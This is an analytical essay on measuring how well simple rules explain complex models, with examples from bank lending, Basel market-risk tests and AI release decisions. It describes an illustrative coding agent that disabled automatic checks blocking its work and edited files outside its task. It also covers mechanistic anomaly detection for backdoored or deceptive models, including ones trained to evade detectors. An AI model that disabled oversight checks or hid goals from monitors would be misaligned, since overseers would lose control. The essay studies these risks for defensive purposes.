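Wang also predicted which medical fundraising campaigns would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network that used the first week of activity was 96% accurate. When seven rules replaced the network for 82% of cases, accuracy fell to 77%, partly because the rules predicted earlier, using only facts available at launch. One rule predicts failure for any campaign launched in June. The data ended in June 2018, so some of those campaigns may not have had time to raise money. Such a rule may be a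 quirk of the data, but people can read it and question it.

In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) tested hybrids that use either rules or a linear formula. For each dataset, the table compares the most accurate complex model with the most accurate small set of rules or decision tree.

| Prediction | Complex model | Simple model | Hybrid's accuracy as transparency rises |
|---|---|---|---|
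| Income above $50,000 | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost flat up to 50% transparency |
| Outcomes for young people exposed to violence | 90.4% | 88.6% | Rises slightly up to 80%, then drops |
| Driver accepts a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Falls steadily |
| Police frisk someone they have stopped | 70.2% | 67.9% | Falls steadily |

Even when transparency is high, some people can be less likely than others to get an explained decision. In one of Wang and Lin's hybrids for the income data, two rules decided 71.6% of cases. Both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income came from the complex model. A bank could reach a transparency of almost 90% with rules that only approve people, and leave every refusal unexplained. It should report transparency separately for approvals and refusals.

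Early hybrids relied on random search, which made it hard to reach a chosen level of transparency. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, replaced random search with a method that finds the best list of rules for a required level. They also found that a hybrid can match or beat the complex model alone. One explanation is that simple rules are less likely to overfit, so using them for the easy cases can prevent some mistakes.

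Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, start with an ordinary decision tree and let some of its branches pass their cases to the complex model. A branch does this if:

complex model's errors + λ × number of cases < tree's errors

Here λ is the penalty for each case left unexplained. Suppose 200 applicants reach a branch, where the tree makes 30 errors and the complex model makes 18. If λ is 0.05, the left side is 18 + 10 = 28, which is less than 30, so the complex model is used for that branch. If λ is 0.1, the left side is 18 + 20 = 38, so the tree is used.

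Across 15 datasets, the hybrid's average accuracy was about 85.4% when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of cases and 83.9% when it had to decide at least three-quarters. More elaborate ways of growing the tree gave no consistent advantage on real data, but they helped on an artificial dataset where the complex model was much better on some inputs than on others. On images of 200 bird species, a tree that used named attributes decided 57% of cases, and the hybrid was as accurate as a standard model that passes its information through the same attributes.

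A bank may also want a guarantee about the cases it gives to a simple model. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, train a small classifier to choose between the simple model and a complex one before either runs. A case is a violation if the simple model's error exceeds the complex model's by more than a set tolerance. They use separate test cases to set a cut-off that keeps violations below a chosen rate with 90% confidence.

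With the most lenient tolerance and a limit of 20%, the simple model handled 66% of cases across 35 datasets, and 12% of those were violations. This is a modest gain, because sending every case to the simple model would have produced a violation rate of about 18%. The guarantee also covers only the overall rate, so violations may be much more common in some groups.

### Replacing the model altogether

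If the rules decide every case, transparency is 100% and nothing is left for the complex model to do. The loan rules would change 500 decisions. On each of these, either the model or the rules must be right, so:

loss of accuracy = (cases where the model is right − cases where the rules are right) / all cases

If the model is right on 300 of the 500 decisions where they disagree and the rules are right on 200, replacing the model with the rules lowers accuracy by 100 / 10,000, or one percentage point. The drop can't exceed five points, because the rules and the model agree on all the other decisions. Calculating the actual drop requires repayment data, which the bank lacks for people it refused.

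In Wang and Lin's comparison, replacing the complex model entirely lowers accuracy by between 1.2 percentage points for income and 9.6 points for coupons, or 120 to 960 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions. The coupon figure is uncertain because the test included only about 400 people and another complex model was only 70.3% accurate.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost and what the bank gains. If each of the 120 extra mistakes costs $200, the total is $24,000, which may be less than the cost of auditing a complex model and handling complaints about decisions nobody can explain. Replacement also removes hidden rules, such as the one about the defunct company. The same loss would be hard to accept in a test for cancer, where 120 extra mistakes could include many missed tumors. For some tasks, such as writing software, no short set of rules performs nearly as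 well as the model, so replacement isn't an option.

### When human review is worth the cost

If the bank keeps the model, it has to decide which disagreements a person should check. Review is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that review corrects a harmful error, L is the loss this avoids, and c is the cost of the review. If a review costs $4 and correcting an error avoids a loss of $200, review is worthwhile when p is above 4/200, or 2%.

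Suppose that reviewing all 500 disagreements would correct eight harmful errors. Then p is 1.6%, and under the rule the bank apparently shouldn't review any of them. But seven of the eight errors are among the 150 disagreements that involve people who recently moved to the country.

| Disagreements reviewed | Errors corrected | p | Cost | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 8 | 1.6% | $2,000 | $1,600 | −$400 |
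| 150 recent arrivals | 7 | 4.7% | $600 | $1,400 | $800 |
| 350 others | 1 | 0.3% | $1,400 | $200 | −$1,200 |

If the bank looks only at the pooled figure, it will miss a group for which review is clearly worthwhile. If the pooled average is above 2%, the bank could also waste money checking many cases with almost no risk. To estimate p for each group, the bank can review a random sample of that group's disagreements. Small samples give rough estimates. For example, seven errors in 150 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%.

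The loss also varies. If a mistake on a large business loan costs $20,000, review is worthwhile when p is above 0.02%. L should also include harm to the applicant. Otherwise the bank will check doubtful approvals, which cost it money, and neglect wrongful refusals. For the defunct company, p is about 1 in 50,000 if the bank knows only that the rules and the model disagree. Checking every disagreement just to find that case would be worthwhile only if missing it cost more than $200,000.

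The value of p also depends on the reviewers. If 5% of flagged decisions are harmful errors and reviewers correct 40% of those, p is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, and review only breaks even. If reviewers also overturn good decisions in 1% of cases, at a cost of $200 each time, p has to exceed 3% for review to be worthwhile.

There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers handle flagged cases. Studies of hybrid models mostly score the decisions, and studies of automatic alarms mostly score the alarms, without testing what a person does next. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they make possible and specify who would act on them. Karelaia and Hogarth's data give some indirect reason for caution, because people's judgments were less accurate on average than simple formulas fitted to those same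 judgments. A reviewer who sees only the facts the model already used may therefore make decisions worse. The bank can check this by mixing old loans with known outcomes into the reviewers' queue.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

Comparing outputs can't reveal when a model reaches the expected decision in an unexpected way. Suppose an applicant with small debts names the defunct company. The rules and the model both approve her, but the model may have done so because of the company's name. This loan does no harm, but examining how the model approved it could reveal the hidden rule before someone with heavy debts uses it.

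Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. The method has three steps:

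1. Collect trusted examples in which the behavior has its normal cause.
2. Explain how the model produces the behavior on those examples.
3. When the behavior occurs on a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag the input if it doesn't.

Looking for the decisions an explanation misses is different from looking for unusual inputs, because an ordinary-looking application may trigger a hidden rule and an applicant with a very rare job may still get a normal decision.

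The second step is the hardest. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", though it considers causal scrubbing a possible starting point. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, proposes explaining the model's good performance on trusted data with a set of features computed from its activations. If those features can't predict the model's performance on a new input, the system flags that input. People wouldn't necessarily have to name the features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point and adds that researchers need better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, because current feature dictionaries identify what is active rather than which mechanism is at work.

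Most detectors built so far use a statistical comparison instead of an explanation. They record activations on trusted examples and measure how far a new activation is from them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested this on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty shortcut when it named Bob. The detector was trained only on easy questions with Alice's name, and it identified Bob's answers to hard questions with an AUC of 0.94.

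Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly responding to the character's name. When they used 16 different names for each character, detection usually got worse. Many detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks, and on several other tasks with Llama 3.1 8B they did little better than chance. The model hadn't properly learned the faulty shortcut in some of those tasks, so there was little to detect, but the detectors also did poorly in others where it had.

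Someone can also train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this problem by making many small changes to the model's weights and recording how each one affects its answers. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, changes that disrupt one tend to disrupt the other. An answer that doesn't vary with any trusted answers is suspicious. On language models with planted triggers, including one trained to evade detectors that use activations, this method had an AUC of at least 0.98.

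The method did much worse when the trigger had been rare in training. On image models, Keenan and colleagues used a score where 0.5 means a defense achieves nothing and 1 is perfect. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, but only 0.63 when 0.1% did, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defense. The method also takes more computing power than comparing activations, and it needs examples for which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers.

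A planted trigger is a fairly clear anomaly. ARC hopes the approach will also catch a model that behaves well during training just to avoid correction, then turns against its developers. But such a model might do both for the same reason, that each action serves its goals at the time. A detector that defines the normal reason broadly would then miss the betrayal, and one that defines it narrowly would flag many harmless cases just because they are new.

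False alarms are expensive even if the definition is right. Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could set the alarm to go off on, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. At a million loan decisions a day, that would produce about 50,000 false alarms, as many as the disagreements with the rules. Reviewing only the cases with both signals would reduce the number. If false alarms and disagreements were independent, both would occur in only 0.25% of cases, or 2,500 a day. Reviewing those to find one bad loan would be worthwhile if missing it cost more than $10,000, compared with $200,000 for reviewing all 50,000. In practice the two signals probably overlap more than this, because unusual applicants tend to set off both. Keenan and colleagues also suggest starting with a detector that uses little computing power and applying their own method only to the cases it flags.

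### When disagreements become more common

The bank should also track how often the rules and the model disagree. In a month with 10,000 applications, the rate would usually stay between 4.6% and 5.4% if it varied only by chance. If it rises to 7.2%, something has changed, but the bank can't tell from the rate whether the problem lies in the model, the rules or the data.

Rerunning the original 10,000 applications helps narrow down the cause. If the rules now miss 720 of them instead of 500, someone has changed the model or how it reads its data. If they still miss 500, the applicants have changed. For example, the rules miss 15% of decisions about recent arrivals and 3.9% of decisions about everyone else. If recent arrivals grow from 10% to 30% of applicants, the overall rate rises to 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 3.9% ≈ 7.2%, even though the rules are no less reliable for either group.

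A change in the applicants can still be a good reason to revise the rules, because the rules now describe a smaller share of decisions, and to re-examine the model, which may be deciding many cases unlike those in its training data. Any cut-off the bank chose using the old applicants also needs checking. Uddin and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer formally holds once new cases come from a different distribution.

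The rate can stay steady while the model's decisions get worse. In a recession, people who would once have repaid may start to default, while the model and the rules keep approving them. The two would still agree 95% of the time, so the bank has to track repayments too.

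## How should the size of the unexplained part affect deployment?

Bank regulators already restrict trading-risk models that leave too much unexplained. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses if the things they trade fall in value. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for national regulators to adopt, allows banks to calculate this capital with a common formula, called the standardized approach, or, with permission, with their own risk models. Banks have reason to want that permission because their own models usually give a lower figure.

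### The Basel test

A bank's risk model may leave out some influences on prices, or value products more simply than the bank's main pricing systems do, so that it runs faster. This makes it a surrogate for those systems, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a fidelity test for each trading desk (a team that trades a particular kind of product). For each of the last 250 trading days, the test compares the desk's profit or loss as calculated by the pricing systems and by the risk model. Both calculations assume that the desk kept its positions from the end of the previous day.

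Two statistics measure how well the figures match:

- The Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best by each figure and measures how closely the two rankings agree. Identical rankings score 1.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares how often each figure falls at or below a given amount. If the pricing systems show a loss of at least $1 million on 10% of days and the risk model does so on 4%, the gap at that amount is 0.06. The statistic is the largest gap at any amount.

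The rank correlation and the KS statistic each catch errors that the other misses. Suppose profits follow a bell curve around zero and the risk model always shows half the real profit. The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1, but the KS statistic is about 0.16. If the risk model instead shows the right profits on the wrong days, the KS statistic is 0 and the correlation is close to 0.

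| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk can use the bank's model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk can use the model, but the bank holds extra capital |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardized approach |

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) proposed this formula for the extra capital:

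surcharge = 0.5 × amber desks' share × (standardized capital − capital from the bank's model)

Suppose a bank's green and amber desks need $100 million in capital under the standardized approach and $60 million under its own model, and amber desks account for 20% of the total. The surcharge is 0.5 × 0.2 × the $40 million difference, or $4 million.

Desks must also pass backtesting, which compares the risk model's estimates with actual losses. The model estimates a loss that the desk should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days a year. If the desk exceeds it on more than 12 days in a year, the desk loses permission to use the model. Like the loan rules, a risk model can match the system it imitates and still be wrong about actual outcomes, so the Committee requires both tests. A red desk gets permission back only when it returns to green and has met the backtesting limits for the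 past 12 months.

The European Union has adopted the same two statistics for its own version of the fidelity test.

### Why the Committee replaced its first version

The Committee's 2016 version of the test used two ratios that banks calculated each month. Unexplained profit is the risk model's figure minus the pricing systems' figure.

mean ratio = average unexplained profit / standard deviation of actual profit

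variance ratio = variance of unexplained profit / variance of actual profit

"Actual profit" here means the pricing systems' figure. The variance ratio is a version of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). A desk breached the test in any month when the mean ratio was outside ±10% or the variance ratio was above 20%. After four breaches in 12 months, it had to use the standardized approach.

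According to the consulting firm KPMG (2018), far too many desks failed, and desks with hedged portfolios failed systematically. Hedging means holding positions whose gains and losses offset each other. Suppose the standard deviation of a desk's daily profit is $1 million and that of its unexplained profit is $100,000. The variance ratio is (0.1 / 1)², or 1%. If hedging cuts the first figure to $200,000 but leaves the second unchanged, the ratio rises to (0.1 / 0.2)², or 25%. The desk then breaches the test's limit, even though it takes less risk and its model is no less accurate in dollars.

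The new test is easier to pass. If profits follow a bell curve and the model's errors are unrelated to the actual profits, the hedged desk has a Spearman correlation of about 0.89, which is well inside the green range. But if hedging cuts the standard deviation of its profits to $100,000, the correlation falls to about 0.69, which is in the red range. So the new statistics reduce the problem with hedging but don't remove it. They can also pass a model that leaves much of the variance unexplained. Under a bell curve, a correlation of 0.80 can leave between a third and a half of it unexplained, depending on how the errors arise.

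In its 2018 proposal, the Committee gave other reasons for the change. It doubted that the ratios could reliably identify poor models, and it said a single month of data might not be representative. It also added the amber zone because an immediate switch to the standardized approach could make a desk's capital requirement jump.

Three industry groups, including the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, welcomed the new design in *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk Industry Response* (2018). They objected to setting exact thresholds before banks had the systems to produce reliable data. They asked for two years to build those systems and two more to monitor real results. Banks benefit from loose thresholds, but the failure of the first version supports the groups' objection.

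### What the law asks of explanations

Regulation B requires US lenders that refuse credit to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons. Under its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The three loan rules can't supply a reason for the 250 rejected applicants who pass all three, and they may give the wrong reason for some of the other 750 refusals. But the law doesn't require a complete explanation, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

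In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators told banks to have independent experts challenge their models, to monitor how the models perform, and to do both more rigorously for models that matter more. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, significantly affect someone. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

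None of these three texts sets a minimum fidelity. A lender whose model has a large residual could still comply with Regulation B if it had another way to find the real reason for each refusal, and a lender whose model has a small residual could still violate it.

### What AI developers base release on

The safety policies of leading AI developers mostly concern what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards around it. No developer is known to make a model's release depend on a measurement of how much of its behavior people can explain.

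Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead bases its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, on eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment. The report supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with evidence from earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior and goals.

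Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is one of several sources of evidence. Anthropic used an interpretability method called natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier Anthropic risk assessment lists "exploratory" interpretability work as support for the claim that its model couldn't have undermined the company's tests. It also lists tests of whether the model could hide messages in its writing and evidence that the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

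METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

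The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, people can release it without understanding much of its behavior. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, while the unexplained part of their behavior may stay just as large. Anthropic's report lists sudden changes in capabilities as a limitation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, says the company had already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

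### Should release depend on understanding?

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed testing how well developers understand their models, whatever methods they use. He argued that tests of behavior can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but are much weaker evidence that it never will, because the model might recognize the tests. To demonstrate understanding, developers might explain a model's performance with causal scrubbing, find flaws that another team has planted, or predict how the model will behave in new situations. Testing those predictions would measure the residual on unfamiliar inputs, where a hidden goal is more likely to show.

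It is hard to decide how much unexplained behavior a deployment standard should allow. A strict standard would block every current model. Even Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder matched a small research model's most likely next word on only about half of test prompts. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to release without understanding it may welcome such a strict standard, while others will see it as a ban. A standard that current models could pass would offer little protection, because a small average residual can't rule out rare harmful behavior.

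*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued for faster progress in interpretability. Amodei hoped that by 2027 it could work like a brain scan, reliably detecting most of a model's problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. But he didn't propose making this a legal condition of release, because he thought the field was too young for lawmakers to know what to require. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models.

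In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers can't rule out deceptive goals in a model while their interpretability tools leave errors and miss concepts, because the deception could be in the part they can't explain. He also doubts that behavioral tests can be highly reliable. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of protection, each of which might catch what the others miss.

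Later experiments mostly support Nanda on reliability. Even with an NLA, the AI auditor that looked for Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden motive found it in at most 15% of attempts. That success rate is useful for one layer of protection but far too low for a condition of release. Repeated attempts with the same tool on the same model are likely to fail for the same reasons, so 19 attempts would probably find the motive less often than the roughly 95% expected if each had an independent 15% chance. Amodei and Nanda mainly disagree about what future tools will achieve, which these results don't settle.

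A more recent proposal asks whether the people making a decision understand enough to make it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI tools can now write convincing safety documents that nobody has properly understood. They would require two additional documents:

- The first explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision, including which simplifications it uses and why they are close enough to the truth.
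- The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker. It separates what they can explain themselves from what they accept on someone else's word, and gives reasons for that trust.

The decision-maker would have to pass tests, such as defending the safety case without help from AI or finding the flaw in a plausible automated argument. They would also list what they don't understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. Gaps that don't affect the decision could remain. For any other gap, the decision-maker would have to close it, justify relying on someone who understands it, or delay the decision.

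This approach explains why the same residual can be acceptable for one purpose but not another. The 500 decisions that the loan rules miss barely affect a forecast of the number of loans, but they matter a great deal to a manager who has to sign refusal letters.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and to the argument of a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Preparing the documents led them to revise the manufacturer's planned system and its safety case. They designed tests for decision-makers but haven't yet tried them on anyone, so there is no evidence that passing the tests leads to better decisions. The list also can't include gaps that nobody has noticed. For example, a bank manager who had never heard of the defunct company couldn't ask whether the decision depended on it.

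### For and against numerical thresholds

With a numerical threshold, the same result has the same consequence no matter who is in charge or how much they want to launch, and outsiders can check whether a company has kept its promise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that someone could verify or prove false. Auditors can't do much with a statement that the company has judged the risk acceptable.

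A threshold makes a company accountable only if missing it has a fixed consequence. For example, a trading desk in the red zone loses permission to use the bank's model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute about whether AI developers should bind themselves similarly. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company's latest safety policy had dropped a commitment to slow or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when the measurements are poor, but it leaves outsiders with less to enforce.

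The main argument against thresholds is that companies can game them. The three loan rules score anywhere from 50% to 90% on completeness, depending on the baseline and ceiling, so a 70% threshold would mostly test the analyst's choice of formula. Developers can also train a model to do well on the test. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened with companies' existing alignment tests.

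Repeating a test can let a bank's rules pass a threshold they should fail, even if the bank runs each test honestly. Suppose a regulator requires the rules to miss at most 5% of decisions, but they actually miss 5.3%. On one random sample of 10,000 applications, they have about a 9% chance of passing. If the bank tests five samples and reports only the best result, the chance rises to nearly 40%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the bank to register each test in advance and report every result.

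An amber zone helps with sampling error. If green ended at 5% and red began at 6%, rules with a true rate of 6% would almost never reach green by luck. The zone wouldn't prevent false precision, which is giving an exact number when it's uncertain what the number measures. For example, the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on loss recovered but only 10% on equivalent computing power. A 95% threshold that sounds demanding on the first measure would be out of reach on the second.

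A threshold can also stop being useful as models improve. The blogger's commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best tests of whether AI can automate research had become too easy to distinguish between models. Outsiders can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later in November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

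Numerical thresholds therefore work best in settings like Basel's, where the bank can calculate both figures every day, a simple formula can replace the model if it fails, and the harm from an error is financial. The loan model meets these conditions fairly well. A chatbot or an autonomous agent usually doesn't, because nobody has an agreed list of the inputs it should face and no simple formula can replace it. For such systems, a threshold is more useful as a trigger for restrictions or further investigation than as proof that release is safe.

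### Choosing the response before seeing the result

A company that decides what a result means only after seeing it can explain away almost anything. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) advises researchers to first write an intervention plan that lists which results would make them trust the model more, investigate it, or reject it. The paper compares this to blinded experiments, in which physicists fix their analysis before looking at the outcome.

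Without a plan, people can rationalize any result. If the loan rules match the model, the analyst may conclude that the model is sound, though the match shows only that it behaves as the analyst expected. If the rules fail for recent arrivals, the analyst may decide that recent arrivals are a special case. Gambhir and colleagues add that people should ask whether they needed the explanation if no possible result would change what they do.

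The company can follow this advice and still meet the banking industry's request to see real data before anyone set thresholds, provided it chooses the thresholds using one set of data and applies them to another. It can run a pilot to learn what results are normal, choose thresholds and responses, and then apply them to new cases without further changes. If the thresholds prove badly chosen, it can revise them for the next round and publish the reason.

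### Two worked decisions

The coding agent's figures, the dollar amounts and all the cut-offs in the following comparison are made up for illustration, and no regulator or developer has adopted them.

A software company wants to use an AI agent that writes code and adds it to the company's product without asking anyone. The explanation of its behavior is that it changes only what each task requires. In a trial of 10,000 tasks, this explanation failed 100 times. In 90 of those, the agent tidied unrelated files. In the other ten, it switched off an automatic check that was blocking its work.

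The other facts favor trusting the bank's loan model more than the company's agent, even though the agent has the smaller residual, at 1% compared with 5%.

| Question | Loan model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the explanation miss? | 5% of decisions and 25% of refusals | 1% of tasks |
| Do the misses follow a pattern? | The rules miss 15% of decisions about recent arrivals and 3.9% of others | One in ten misses involves disabling a check |
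| What is the worst plausible case? | A bad loan of $50,000 | Deleted customer data, at a cost of $1 million |
| Who bears the cost of ordinary mistakes? | The bank and wrongly refused applicants | The company and its customers |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually for refusals, rarely for payouts | Yes before the code ships, often not afterward |
| What else would catch a mistake? | The rules run alongside the model, and staff can hold payments | Automatic checks, which the agent can disable |
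| Decision | Deploy with targeted review | Keep the agent isolated and have a person approve every change |

The difference in the worst case is especially important. Suppose neither system caused a disaster in its 10,000 trial cases. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, disasters would cost the loan model an average of $15 per application (0.0003 × $50,000). They would cost the agent an average of $300 per task, or $600,000 a day if it does 2,000 tasks. The real losses may be far below these upper limits, but we can't tell that from the trials.

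More testing would lower the limits slowly, and making the worst case less harmful is often cheaper. The bank could hold every payout above $5,000 when the rules and the model disagree. If every disastrous approval caused such a disagreement, the limit would fall from $15 to $1.50 per application. The software company could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to customer data. If the sandbox stopped 99.9% of attempts to reach that data, the limit would fall from $300 to $0.30 per task.

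The company needs evidence for that 99.9% too. To establish it with 95% confidence, the company would have to see the sandbox stop about 3,000 planted attempts in a row, and the attempts would have to resemble what the agent might really try. The company also has to check that its safeguards stay switched on. According to the same blogger, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters for chemical and biological risks.

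Under the decision in the table, the bank would send disagreements about recent arrivals to a reviewer, since earlier figures showed this was worth the cost. It would also find the real reason for each refusal that the rules can't explain, or have a person decide the case again. The software company would remove the agent's permission to change checks, because those ten cases weaken the protection against all the others. Before the next test, both would write down what would change their decisions.

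| Response | Loan model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the limits | At most 5% of decisions missed overall and 10% in any large group, and reviewers find few harmful errors | No attempt to disable a check in 30,000 new tasks, and the sandbox stops 3,000 planted attempts |
| Keep the limits | Any result between the other two | Any result between the other two |
| Withdraw the system | More than 20% missed in any large group, or repayments show that the rules decide better | Any attempt to escape the sandbox or interfere with monitoring |

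If the agent completed 30,000 tasks without trying to disable a check, the upper limit on how often it tries would fall to about 1 in 10,000. That might justify letting it make small changes without approval, but not giving it access to customer data. The company will be under more pressure than the bank to excuse a bad result, because without the agent it has to return to slower work by people, while the bank can fall back on the rules if the loan model fails.

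These decisions apply only to the versions tested and the ways the companies use them. If the agent's developer releases a more capable model, the old trial provides little evidence of what the new model could do with the same permissions, so the company should repeat the trial before switching. The company may also depend on the developer for evidence it can't gather itself. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models don't currently give customers safety cases to build on. They also point to the problem of code already in shipped products. If the robot manufacturer finds a pattern in its agent's mistakes a year after release, it can stop using the agent that day, but its customers' robots may still be running the code.
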